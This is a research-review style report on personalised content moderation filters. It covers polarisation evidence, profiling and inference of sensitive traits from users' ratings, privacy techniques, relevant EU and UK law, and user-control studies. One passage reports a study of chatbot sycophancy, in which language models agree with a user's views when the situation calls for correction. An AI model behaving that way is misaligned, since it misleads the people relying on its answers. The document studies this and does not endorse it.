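Gürkan and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation could create echo chambers and increase polarisation, but word counts are poor evidence for this. They don't show whether the hidden comments disagreed with the reader, and a strict threshold applied to everyone would change the vocabulary just as much. The study measured information loss as lost content, which can't show whether users would leave. The simulation doesn't include the passage of time, so it can't test a feedback loop either. Gürkan and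 colleagues themselves call for more advanced methods and research on how communities change.

*F*** You Biden* (2026) found that replies on X between Republicans and Democrats were slightly more toxic than replies within either party. A toxicity filter that ignored politics would therefore hide a slightly larger share of replies by political opponents than of replies by members of the user's own party.

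Yet most of what a filter hides can come from the user's own side, as *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found for hidden political posts whose affiliation was clear. This can happen even when the filter hides a larger share of the other side's posts. Suppose a feed contains 90 posts from the user's side, 10% of them toxic, and 10 from the other side, 20% of them toxic. The filter hides nine posts from the user's side and two from the other, so the other side's share of the feed falls only from 10% to 9%.

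That experiment also found harms unrelated to polarisation. Among its 664 participants, six weeks of filtering raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding randomly chosen non-toxic posts had no such effect on the symptom index. The researchers suggest that the filter removed both hostility and contact with people who mattered to the users.

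Direct tests of polarisation give the entrenchment argument little support. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of several thousand Facebook, X and Reddit users for six months around the 2024 US election. One version, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party relative to one's own) by 0.042 standard deviations. This effect is tiny, but it is in the opposite direction from the one critics fear. Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, but the two versions didn't differ significantly, so the reduction can't be attributed to demotion alone.

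Stray and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which showing fewer posts from like-minded sources or switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. A filter that slightly reduces the share of opposing posts is a much smaller change, so it is unlikely to have a large effect. However, these experiments altered individual feeds, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* argues that such results can't be used to predict what happens when a whole society's feeds change.

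A feed can become less toxic without becoming less varied. In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American Bluesky users, a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026).

The experiments test whether exposure changes people. Because none of these filters learned from the user's own flags, the results don't show whether a personal filter would keep shifting in one direction.

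### Why a chatbot is a different case

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy in chatbots as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Across 14 language models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Another person's profile made little difference. The users were synthetic. Each test consisted of a single answer, so the study doesn't show a bias growing over time.

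A chatbot can respond to Carl's prejudice with new arguments for it, whereas a filter can only hide other people's posts or leave them visible. The filter's task is to predict Carl's rating, so a prediction that matches his prejudice isn't an error.

The second failure is over-personalisation, in which a model applies a stored preference where it doesn't belong. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) found that models can often tell that a preference doesn't apply but use it anyway. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide whether each one applied. When it had to write an answer, the same preferences still appeared strongly in the text, averaging 9.44 out of 10. A filter may avoid much of this problem because it only has to make a decision, not write an answer.

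PRISM is more like a chatbot than most filters are, because its severity scores can depend on the user's profile. If Sofia's profile inflates the score of a mild remark, the filter may hide the remark, and she can't show that she wouldn't have minded it.

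## Profiling: what the model learns about its users

A filter that learns from Sofia's flags also keeps a record of what upsets her. The record may contain sensitive facts she stated herself, and someone who studies it may be able to infer others she never told the platform.

| Sensitive fact | What the user might state | What the user's ratings might suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Party or ideology in a questionnaire | Flags insults against one party but not the other |
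| Religion | Faith, or how important it is | Flags even mild jokes about one faith |
| Sexual orientation or gender identity | Identity in a questionnaire | Accepts reclaimed slurs that most readers flag |
| Past abuse | Having been a target of toxic content | Flags anything that resembles a threat |
| Emotional state or health | A request to hide posts about eating disorders | Reports strong distress at ordinary news |

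Research models already use some of this information. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) used prompts stating that a reader "has been personally targeted by toxic comments". Inferences from ratings are less certain, because people can flag jokes about a faith they don't share.

### What researchers have inferred from ratings

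Sorensen and colleagues sorted people who had answered the OpinionQA survey into two groups by value profile. One group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. The sorting method had no access to anyone's stated ideology, but it did have their answers to political questions, so the political split isn't surprising.

By contrast, four groups formed in the same way from the toxicity ratings in DICES were spread almost evenly across every demographic category in the dataset. DICES doesn't record raters' politics, so the groups could still differ politically. But the contrast suggests that the risk depends on what people rate. Flags on comments about an election are probably better evidence of a user's politics than flags on everyday insults.

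Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, found that a much simpler profile was linked to demographics. They learned a vector for each possible label and described each annotator by the average of the vectors for the labels that person had used. This profile reflects how often someone chose each label, but not for which texts. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, the profiles formed five clusters, and the most common demographic traits differed from cluster to cluster.

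The researchers chose the number of clusters by looking at a plot and didn't measure how accurately a cluster predicts anyone's traits. They suggest that profiles built from ratings of tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and Covid-19 reflect political beliefs, but they had no data on those annotators' politics. Deng and colleagues argue that their method protects privacy because it doesn't use demographic features. Their clusters weaken this argument, since a model can learn something that correlates with an attribute it isn't given.

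Jaggi's team came closer to a direct test. They used the Kumar data to predict annotators' demographics from their survey answers about life online.

| Attribute | Accuracy from survey answers | Accuracy of always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% |
| Education | 57% | 52% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 81% |

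Using the survey answers, the model predicted the first four attributes 5 to 11 percentage points more accurately than guessing. It was wrong about most people's LGBT status. The paper also reports 47% accuracy for race against a baseline of 9%, but that baseline requires at least 12 racial categories, so the apparent gain is unreliable.

These predictions used survey answers, and the published results don't include a test with rating histories alone. Jaggi and colleagues mention in an appendix that the vectors their recommender-style model learned for annotators didn't separate by demographics. This is only mildly reassuring because the model barely improved on its baseline, so its vectors may have contained little information of any kind about the annotators.

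Research on recommender systems offers more evidence. *RAID* (2025) describes the usual attack, whose targets include political views and sexual orientation:

1. The attacker collects the rating histories of users who have disclosed the attribute.
2. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the ratings.
3. The attacker applies the classifier to users who haven't disclosed it.

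Inferring a private attribute may require only a few users to disclose it. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites an attack that inferred gender from ratings after a small set of users had disclosed theirs, and other work in which the learned user vectors leaked private attributes. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) reports that film ratings predicted gender with 80% accuracy. It also proposes a faster attack, in which the system asks users to rate the films that would reveal the most about the private attribute. A moderation platform that asks new users to rate some comments could do the same. If it chose comments that divide conservatives from liberals, it could infer users' political leanings from their ratings.

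The 80% figure doesn't apply to moderation. Men and women may have clearly different tastes in films, but their toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. None of these studies tested directly how often an attack on the profiles in a personalised moderation model recovers a user's politics, religion or sexual orientation.

An attacker who combines many ratings may be able to infer a reader's group accurately, even if group membership is only weakly linked to each rating. In the earlier example, very religious readers flagged 43% of comments and non-religious readers 29%. If everyone flagged at exactly their group's rate, an attacker with 100 ratings per person could classify anyone with more than 36 flags as very religious and be correct about 93% of the time.

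Real people also differ within each group. If their flagging rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the same attack would be right only about 63% of the time, and more ratings would hardly help. The attacker would then need to know which comments people had flagged, which is recorded in a rating history but not in a single threshold.

### Exposure, reuse and false conclusions

Exposure happens when someone learns a true fact that the user wanted to keep private. It can result from a data breach, a curious employee or a relative who opens the user's settings. The harm doesn't depend on what the platform intended. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want their underlying values exposed, and suggest that it may be better to let them write their own profiles and choose what to include.

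Reuse means that the platform, or someone who obtains its data, uses the profile for a purpose other than filtering. An advertiser might pay to reach people who react strongly to frightening posts. Police might ask for a list of users whose filters let threats through. Reuse can harm users even if they were happy to share the information for filtering. The moderation studies don't document such cases, so there is no estimate of how common reuse is.

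False conclusions can harm even people whose profiles contain no secrets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have a sensitive trait and a classifier is right 80% of the time, both for people with the trait and for people without it. It correctly identifies 40 of the 50 but also wrongly labels 190 of the other 950 as having the trait. About 83% of the people it labels don't have it.

Lenient users face a particular risk of this kind. In the experiment by Moscato and colleagues, the personalised model missed more than half of the comments that lenient annotators considered hateful. An investigator who treated those predictions as evidence of a person's views would think many lenient users more tolerant of hate than they are. Keeping the data secret would prevent this use without making the profile more accurate.

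### Judging a post by its author

Some abuse detectors use a profile of the poster because the same words can mean different things from different people. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) gives the example "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!", which could be a woman's joke about herself or a man's insult. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2019) argues for looking at the poster's contacts too, because earlier research suggests that hateful content tends to come from people who share stereotypes and form communities around them.

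Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, tested ten author features on tweets in three languages. The features covered gender (guessed mainly from names), numbers of followers and friends, activity, and profile settings. These are the average F1 scores:

| Language | Text only | With all author features | With the best group of features |
|---|---|---|---|
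| English | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 (all) |
| Portuguese | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 (followers and friends) |
| German | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 (profile settings) |

With all author features, the English classifier found 1,048 of 1,444 hateful tweets. The paper reports 623 for the text-only classifier, but that classifier's reported recall of 0.58 implies about 840, so the improvement was probably smaller than reported. False alarms rose from 164 to 275.

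The gain is puzzling because Unsvåg and Gambäck had first compared hateful posters with the others and found no trait that distinguished them. The features probably helped the classifier recognise particular people. A few authors wrote most of the English dataset. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) retrieved 9,523 of its tweets for *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, and three accounts had posted 6,595 of them. An author's follower count is the same for every tweet if the researchers retrieve it only once, so it can identify the author. The Portuguese and German datasets have only two or three tweets per author, and the features helped less consistently there. Unsvåg and Gambäck attribute the difference mainly to dataset size, which could also be true.

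The same doubt applies to larger gains from social-network data. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova report that profiles built from Twitter connections and tweets raised F1 on the English dataset from 72% to 79% for racism and from 72% to 84% for sexism. They warn that when a few people write most of a dataset, a model can overfit to those people's behaviour.

They consider profiles learned from a social network safer than simple traits such as gender or race, which could lead a model to treat every comment from one group as abusive. But they want systems to judge comments, not to label people or communities as abusive, because a platform might stop someone with that label from joining even a conversation meant to repair the damage. They also warn that people who notice a detector is more likely to flag a group's posts could report that group's harmless posts to get them removed.

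These limits don't fully answer the objection to judging people by their network. A researcher who follows extremists to study them may have much the same connections as a supporter. If both post the same ambiguous sentence, a network-based detector may remove the researcher's post because of the accounts the researcher follows, even though it formally judges only the post.

A detector trained without user profiles can still encode who wrote a text. Meisenbacher's team trained BERT to detect hate speech from text alone, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the author from BERT's internal vectors. Among 25 Reddit users, the classifier was right 39.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for always guessing the most frequent author. With the ordinary version of BERT, it was right 40.7% of the time, so training on hate speech hadn't created the problem. On Twitter, with ten authors,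 that training raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.2%. The researchers didn't test whether they could also infer traits such as politics.

### What the law requires

Article 4(4) of both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. A filter that predicts a user's judgements from their past ratings therefore fits the definition.

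The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, applies the definition to online safety in *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* Under this guidance, a one-off assessment counts as profiling even if the platform deletes the result. The output, such as a score for how likely an account is to break the rules, is probably personal information. The guidance mainly concerns tools that look for harassers, fraudsters or fake accounts, so it is most relevant to profiles of people who post, but a reader's filter still falls under the general definition.

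Article 9 gives extra protection to information about ethnicity, politics, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other matters. A platform needs a specific justification to process it, such as the user's explicit consent. According to the ICO, inferences count as this kind of information if the platform intends to make them or to treat people differently because of them, "whether or not the inference is correct". If a moderator happens to notice signs of someone's religion, that usually doesn't count.

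The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), holding that Article 9 can apply whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. A European platform that stores flags on political or religious comments may therefore need explicit consent even if it never tries to infer anyone's beliefs.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Hiding an insult in Sofia's feed at her own request is unlikely to qualify, but banning a poster because of a risk score might. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this article with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but keep tighter limits on those that use the sensitive categories. The ICO states that the Act's data-protection provisions are now in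 force, although its guidance on profiling tools still refers to Article 22.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. The Act's definition of a recommender system includes software that determines the order or prominence of content, so it should cover a personal filter that moves comments down. It is less clear whether it covers one that only hides them. Offering a general model as the alternative would satisfy the requirement. Article 26 bans advertising based on profiling that uses the sensitive categories of data, which limits one way platforms could reuse the profiles.

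The emotion recognition rules in the EU's AI Act appear not to cover emotional profiles built without biometric data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. A model that predicts Sofia's anger from a comment and her past ratings uses no such data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices also exclude emotion analysis of written text, though they treat typing rhythm as biometric. The GDPR still applies to the profile. The AI Act also bans systems that use profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, which would rule out some uses by the police.

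These rules may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act, so developers should check the current consolidated texts.

### Technical protections and what they cost

| Technique | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Less data | Facts that the platform never collects | Facts that someone can infer from the rest |
| Storage on the device | The profile, from the platform and its staff | The profile, to anyone who can open the device |
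| Federated learning | Raw ratings during training | Traces of the ratings in what the device sends |
| Differential privacy | One user's contribution to a shared model | That user's own stored profile |
| Group profiles | Details that set a user apart from the group | Which group the user belongs to |

Leaving out demographics often reduces accuracy only slightly. When Jaggi and colleagues gave their models rating histories and survey answers, adding demographics reduced the average error by only 0.01 on a five-point scale for three of the four models, though by 0.08 for the fourth. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about "privacy by design", that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and can violate their privacy. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a few demographic answers can identify someone if the combination is rare.

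Replacing demographic questions with harmless-looking ones only partly protects users' privacy. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that survey questions whose answers correlate with demographics let developers adjust the balance between privacy and certainty about a person's group. But the more closely the answers correlate with a sensitive trait, the more accurately someone can infer that trait from them.

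Sofia's phone could store her thresholds or rating history and apply them to comments after they arrive. This needn't reduce accuracy if the phone can run the same model, but a smaller model may predict less well. None of the studies measured this loss of accuracy for a personalised filter.

**Federated learning** trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each device trains a copy on its own data and sends only its model changes to a central server, which combines them. *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with ordinary training on five Twitter datasets, using up to 50 simulated users with 100 tweets each. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful tweet above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

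| Dataset | AUC with central training | AUC with federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Cyberbullying | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Hateful | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Sarcastic | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Part of the loss came from limited training. With 628 simulated users and five times as many rounds, the federated model reached about 0.85 on the abusive tweets. One round of training took about 14 seconds on a laptop.

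However, Leonidou and colleagues trained a general model. They simulated users by dividing existing datasets into equal parts, each with the same share of harmful tweets, so the model had no personal standards to learn. The results could be quite different for users who disagree about what is harmful. *Federated Learning for Exploiting Annotators’ Disagreements in Natural Language Processing* is closer to personalisation because it learns from each annotator's opinions separately.

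Keeping data on the device also doesn't guarantee that it stays private. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) describes attacks that inferred age, accent, emotion and a speech disorder from speech recognition models with better-than-chance accuracy. Some traits were much easier to infer than others. A voice directly reflects all these traits, so ratings of text may leak less.

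**Differential privacy.** This technique adds random noise to training so that no single user can affect the result very much. For any possible outcome, it guarantees that:

P(outcome with Sofia's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for a small chance that the main guarantee fails. Leonidou's team added differential privacy to federated learning on the abusive tweets:

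| ε | e^ε | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | About 0.85 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | About 0.65 to 0.68 |

The settings with modest losses give fairly weak guarantees. At ε = 3, Sofia's data could make an outcome up to 20 times more likely. The researchers also set δ to 0.001, which is high for 628 users. A system that published each user's data with probability 0.001 would satisfy that δ but would expose at least one person in nearly half of all runs. The formal guarantee doesn't rule this out, though nothing suggests that their system behaved this way.

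Losses may be smaller in other applications. *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2021) reports that a differentially private recommender lost very little quality. But differential privacy conflicts with personalised moderation at a more basic level, since it limits how much one person can influence the model, while a personal profile is useful because that person determines it. A platform could resolve this by adding noise to the shared part of the model and keeping the personal part on the user's device.

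Adding the noise to the texts can be far more damaging. Meisenbacher and colleagues rewrote posts with differentially private methods before training hate speech detectors on them. On the smaller Reddit dataset, accuracy fell from 89% to about 70% with the methods that hid authors best. About 68% of those posts weren't hateful, so labelling every post as not hateful would have been almost as accurate.

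Removing only names and similar details kept accuracy at about 90%, but a classifier could still identify the author nearly as often as before. The proposed method, AgnoSpeech, did better by keeping only the 60% of words that matter most for detecting hate. One version kept accuracy at 89.6% on the same dataset and cut author identification from 39.8% to 16.7%. The trade-off was worse on Twitter, where the more thorough version reduced accuracy from 91% to 83.9% and author identification only from 88.2% to 72.9%.

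Meisenbacher and colleagues also report much larger privacy gains against a separate attacker, whose success rate on Twitter dropped from 87% to 11% or less with several methods that mainly removed names. But they trained this attacker on the original posts and didn't retrain it on the altered ones. The author classifier, which they did retrain, still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so an attacker who retrained on altered posts could probably regain most of the lost success rate.

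**Group profiles.** Sorensen and colleagues propose shared value profiles partly to ease privacy concerns. Sharing profiles reduced accuracy slightly for toxicity and political opinions, and more for hate speech. *Beyond Majority Voting* needs only anonymous identification numbers to group annotators. But it compares the final predictions with majority labels, so its good results don't show how much accuracy each user would lose.

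A profile shared by thousands of people can still reveal something important about each of them. In the political survey, knowing which of the two groups someone belonged to was almost the same as knowing their ideology. The platform also needs a person's ratings to choose their group, unless it sends all the group profiles to their device, which then picks the best match.

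## User control and limits on personalisation

Who writes Sofia's profile affects how much the platform learns about her and how easily she can correct mistakes. For example, the platform needs her ratings to assign her a group profile, but not if she picks the group herself. Sofia can state her own rules, for instance by blocking a word or setting a threshold. The system can also infer rules from her flags and other behaviour, or she can subscribe to settings written by an organisation she trusts.

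| Profile | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Hidden inferences, and drift caused by mistaken flags | The work of setting it up, and dislikes the user didn't foresee |
| Inferred | Most of that work | Profiling, and wrong conclusions the user may never notice |
| Inherited | Having to read abuse in order to train a filter | Differences between the group's judgement and the user's, and what the choice of group reveals |

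In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between implicit signals that a language model can adapt to, such as cues in a conversation, and explicit ones, such as ratings and stated preferences. They argue that implicit signals make profiling more likely, while explicit ratings do more to reinforce selection bias, because people rate only what they see. A filter that learns from flags may have both problems, because users flag content explicitly but the system infers the thresholds.

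Inherited profiles are the least developed of the three. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* proposes that users subscribe to profiles from civil society organisations or community advocates, but its experiments didn't include any such profiles.

### What users want to control

For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 social media users for about 80 minutes each. Participants tried four controls on a simulated feed of 30 comments from the Kumar data. The controls were a word filter, a switch that hid all toxic comments, and two sliders. One slider hid comments above a chosen toxicity level, and the other hid a chosen proportion of toxic comments at random.

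Participants understood the word filter at once but found it crude. An Australian pointed out that a word many people find offensive is often harmless in Australia. Another participant could think of 20 or 30 ways to write a blocked word so that the filter missed it. Participants also had to think up slurs and type them in to use the filter.

The sliders saved that effort, but people didn't know what "toxicity" covered or why the system ranked one insult above another. One person suggested replacing the five levels with three, because neighbouring levels looked the same. The small feed may have caused part of this problem, but the researchers had used only comments whose toxicity ratings differed by at most one point, so a real feed might be more confusing. Examples of what each level would hide made the slider clearer, but they also showed people the comments they wanted to avoid.

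Many participants preferred weak filters because they worried about missing relevant posts, not because they tolerated abuse. A woman who had received rape threats wanted to see threatening posts because they could warn of danger offline. Another wanted to know if someone she followed started posting misogyny, so that she could unfollow them. Inferring tolerance of abuse from these participants' filter settings would therefore be a mistake, and a system that learned from their toxicity ratings would hide posts they wanted to see.

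Some participants refused to do this work at all. One, who used social media to unwind at lunch, objected to "designing or customizing or engineering" for free. Two others argued that platforms should pay for their settings, which would be valuable training data. One of them also wanted ready-made word lists and the ability to see what her friends had blocked, which amounts to an inherited profile. Jhaver and colleagues point to FilterBuddy as a model. This tool lets YouTube creators import whole categories of offensive words and then change individual entries.

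Most participants still expected the platform to remove the worst content by default, partly because children and people with little technical knowledge may be unable to set up a filter. They also agreed that some posts, such as health information and news of missing children, should get past every personal filter.

The researchers chose interviewees who seemed likely to benefit from these tools, so the interviews show a range of views but not how common each one is. For evidence of how common they are, the researchers cite a survey of 983 American adults, in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech. Nearly half didn't, so a platform that left hate speech entirely to personal filters would go against many users' wishes.

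### What targets of hate speech want

In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 23 disabled social media users about filters for ableist hate. After short interviews, the participants discussed mock-ups of filters in eight focus groups.

Most participants wanted to filter by type of abuse, such as slurs or accusations of faking a disability, rather than by intensity. One man found patronising comments harder to deal with than open hate speech, because he could block someone who posted hate speech but felt he had to educate someone who was patronising. A single toxicity threshold would serve him badly because it would hide slurs before patronising remarks.

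Participants also preferred on/off switches to sliders, whereas most of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed liked the finer control of sliders. This may be because the sliders in Jhaver's study covered toxicity in general, while these covered abuse of people like the participants themselves. One participant, who found accusations of faking the most upsetting kind of abuse, saw no reason to let even a few through.

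The mock-ups included three alternatives to hiding a comment completely: an AI-written milder version, a warning that named the type of ableism, and a general warning. Most participants disliked the milder version. They found it dishonest or patronising, and pointless when everyone else could read the original. Systems such as DIY-MOD, which alter posts for one user, may face the same objections.

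Warnings were more popular because they left the choice to the reader. But one participant expected to click through them about 80% of the time out of curiosity, and a few people didn't want a click-through button at all. A system that treated these clicks as tolerance for the content would misjudge the user's preferences.

Participants doubted that AI could tell ableist comments from comments about disability. They feared that a filter would hide posts by friends who call themselves "cripple", or discussions of history that quote old terms. They asked for an undo button, a way to see what the filter had removed, and exemptions for trusted accounts. Exemptions are a simple way to handle reclaimed slurs, whose meaning depends on the speaker, but they work only for accounts the user already knows.

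Disagreements within a group also show a limit of profiles inherited from an organisation. Some deaf people call themselves "hearing impaired", while others find the term offensive. If a disability organisation's filter blocked the term, subscribers would stop seeing posts by some of the people it represents.

Several participants wanted to know about threats even if a filter hid other abuse. Google's experimental browser extension Tune carries a warning that it isn't meant for direct targets of harassment, who may need to see threats for their safety. Heung and colleagues recommend that filters notify users of physical threats instead of hiding them.

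The participants' main objection was that other people would still see the abuse, which no setting could address. One participant asked why platforms delete more widely recognised forms of hate speech but leave ableism up.

Because the study used mock-ups, it shows what participants expected to want, not how they would use a working filter. All of them had disclosed their disability online, and 14 were content creators or influencers, who often need to know what others are saying about them. Disabled people who post less may prefer stricter filters.

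### Settings on real platforms

Jhaver and colleagues report that in 2023, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter offered word filters and sensitivity settings. Instagram's sensitivity setting had three levels. Tumblr and Bluesky let users hide a category of content, show it, or put it behind a blur or warning. Heung and colleagues describe Twitch's AutoMod, which lets streamers filter discrimination, sexual content, hostility and profanity.

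These settings are all stated profiles. Many platforms also used inferred profiles, ranking posts by a user's past behaviour. Jhaver and colleagues note that ranking a type of post lower can have much the same effect as filtering it out. A user could therefore have both a stated and an inferred filter but see only the stated one on the settings page.

The wording of a control also affects how people react to it. In 2021, Intel presented Bleep, a filter for voice chat in games, with sliders for categories such as misogyny and aggression. Critics objected that it seemed to let players choose how much racism to hear. Twitch had a similar slider that caused no such outcry. Jhaver and colleagues suggest this was because Twitch's labels described how much abuse the tool would remove, while Intel's described how much would remain.

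### Law, organisation, user

The interviewees wanted platforms to deal with the worst content and leave the rest to them. Kirk and colleagues recommend a similar hierarchy for personalised language models. An earlier version of their paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), divides it into three tiers:

1. **Law.** The company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence.
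2. **The organisation.** That company, or one that builds a product on the model, can add its own restrictions and requirements.
3. **The user.** Each user can choose freely within the limits set by the other two tiers.

A lower tier can never override a higher one. A social media platform would therefore remove illegal posts for everyone, then remove posts that break its own rules, and let personal filters sort the rest. The organisation could also require some content to pass every filter, as the interviewees thought health information should.

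The hierarchy is hardest to apply to content that is legal, degrades a group, and has a willing reader. Suppose Ben, the lenient annotator, follows an account that jokes about disabled people being a burden, and he wants to see the jokes. They don't threaten anyone or call for violence, and no law in Ben's country prohibits them. The EU's minimum standard on hate speech doesn't cover disability either.

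The law permits the jokes and Ben's preference is clear, so under the hierarchy the outcome depends entirely on the platform's rules. *Personalisation within bounds* leaves open which principles an organisation should use to write those rules.

The two versions of the paper contain arguments for both answers. According to the earlier one, a user might want a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but a racist one could harm other people and society. The later one cites the view that users should control what they see, even if others find it offensive, except for the most harmful and illegal content. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a racist chatbot produces new racist text, whereas a filter only decides whether Ben sees an existing post.

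Under Gârbacea's test, behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as a chatbot's tone, can be personalised, but behaviour that affects other people must be the same for everyone. The test doesn't settle Ben's case, because the answer depends on whether reading the jokes changes how he treats disabled people, which the experiments on lenient annotators didn't measure.

Gârbacea places sensitive and value-laden topics between these two categories, allowing a system to personalise them only with safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns. A platform could apply this by leaving the jokes on the account's own page, where Ben could still read them, but never recommending them, even if his profile suggests he would enjoy them.

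This compromise is reasonable while the evidence of harm to others is so limited, but disabled people could still come across the jokes, and so could anyone inclined to act on them. The case for removal is stronger when someone posts such a joke as a reply to a disabled person, because the harm no longer depends on what Ben does after reading it.

### Profiles that users can edit

Gârbacea proposes that users be able to view, correct, delete and reset what a system has learned about them, and that preferences they enter themselves take priority over inferred ones. These proposals are for language models, and the paper doesn't test them.

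People might need to correct their profiles. *Personalisation within bounds* gives the example of a system that took the sentence "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker values benevolence. The speaker could remove such a guess if the profile were editable and in plain language.

Sorensen and colleagues found that their model's predictions followed the meaning of a written value profile, but they didn't ask people to edit their own profiles. Researchers could test whether such edits improve predictions by having people correct their profiles and then rate new comments. If the corrections help, the model's loss on those ratings should be lower with the edited profiles than with the originals.

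Giving users' stated preferences priority over their flags would stop mistaken flags from gradually changing the filter. But if a user writes that she accepts insults and then flags ten of them, the system has to ignore either what she wrote or what she flagged. It could ask her which to follow, though people who dislike configuring filters may not welcome the question.

### Falling back on the population

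When a profile is uncertain, a system can rely more on what most people think. PRISM starts new users at the population's median thresholds. While confidence in a profile is low, it can also instruct its language models to give more weight to population norms in ambiguous cases. The researchers didn't test either feature separately.

Because PRISM gives this instruction in words, it is hard to know how strongly the models follow it. A formula would be more predictable:

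threshold = κ × user's own threshold + (1 − κ) × population median

Suppose Sofia's first 20 ratings suggest a threshold of 0.30 for insults, the population median is 0.50, and the confidence value κ is 0.2. Her filter would use a threshold of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.46, so a few mistaken flags would have little effect.

However, if 0.30 really is Sofia's standard, she keeps seeing insults scored between 0.30 and 0.46 that she wanted to avoid. The fallback therefore works worst for people with unusual standards and makes no difference to a user whose standard matches the median.

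An inherited profile could be a better starting point for them. If Sofia subscribes to a group with a threshold of 0.35, the same formula gives 0.34. This combination is untested, and it would help only if the group's standard were closer to hers than the median is. Gârbacea suggests that a system could also ask the user when its prediction is uncertain, which is more precise but adds work.

### A safety minimum

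*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* proposes that the platform keep responsibility for basic safety, with personal settings applying only to cases that depend heavily on context. It also calls for "opt-out" protection from severe toxicity, but the term is ambiguous. If it means that users can switch the protection off, Ben could remove the minimum protection for himself, which he couldn't do under the hierarchy of law, organisation and user.

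PRISM's experiments didn't include a safety minimum. Moscato and colleagues tested one, their boundary classifier, on annotators' ratings and test sentences, but not on posts that lawyers had judged.

Personal filters could also lead platforms to lower the minimum itself. Jhaver and colleagues expect that platforms may leave up more borderline content once users can easily filter it. They see this as a gain for free speech, but it also moves work from the platform to the people the content targets. Users who never adjust their filters would see more abuse than before. Platforms therefore need to combine a minimum with sensible default settings, which Jhaver and colleagues also recommend.

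### Protection against malicious raters

Some people may rate content dishonestly to change what others see. The damage they can do depends on how the system uses their ratings. If a user flags harmless Muslim holiday greetings, a purely personal filter hides them only from that user. But many designs also use people's ratings to train a shared model, calculate population thresholds or build group profiles, so dishonest ratings can affect other users.

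The choice of average affects how much fake accounts can shift the result. Suppose 900 honest users have thresholds spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and someone creates 100 fake accounts with a threshold of 1. The mean rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the median rises to about 0.51. PRISM's use of the median for new users therefore gives some protection, though its experiments treated every annotator's ratings as a valid perspective and didn't test an attack.

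Removing raters who disagree with the majority would be a poor defence, because it would also remove the honest minority that personalisation is meant to serve. Carl's ratings may be sincere. A platform can avoid judging sincerity by limiting each account's influence on the shared parts of the system, but an attacker can get around this limit by creating more accounts.

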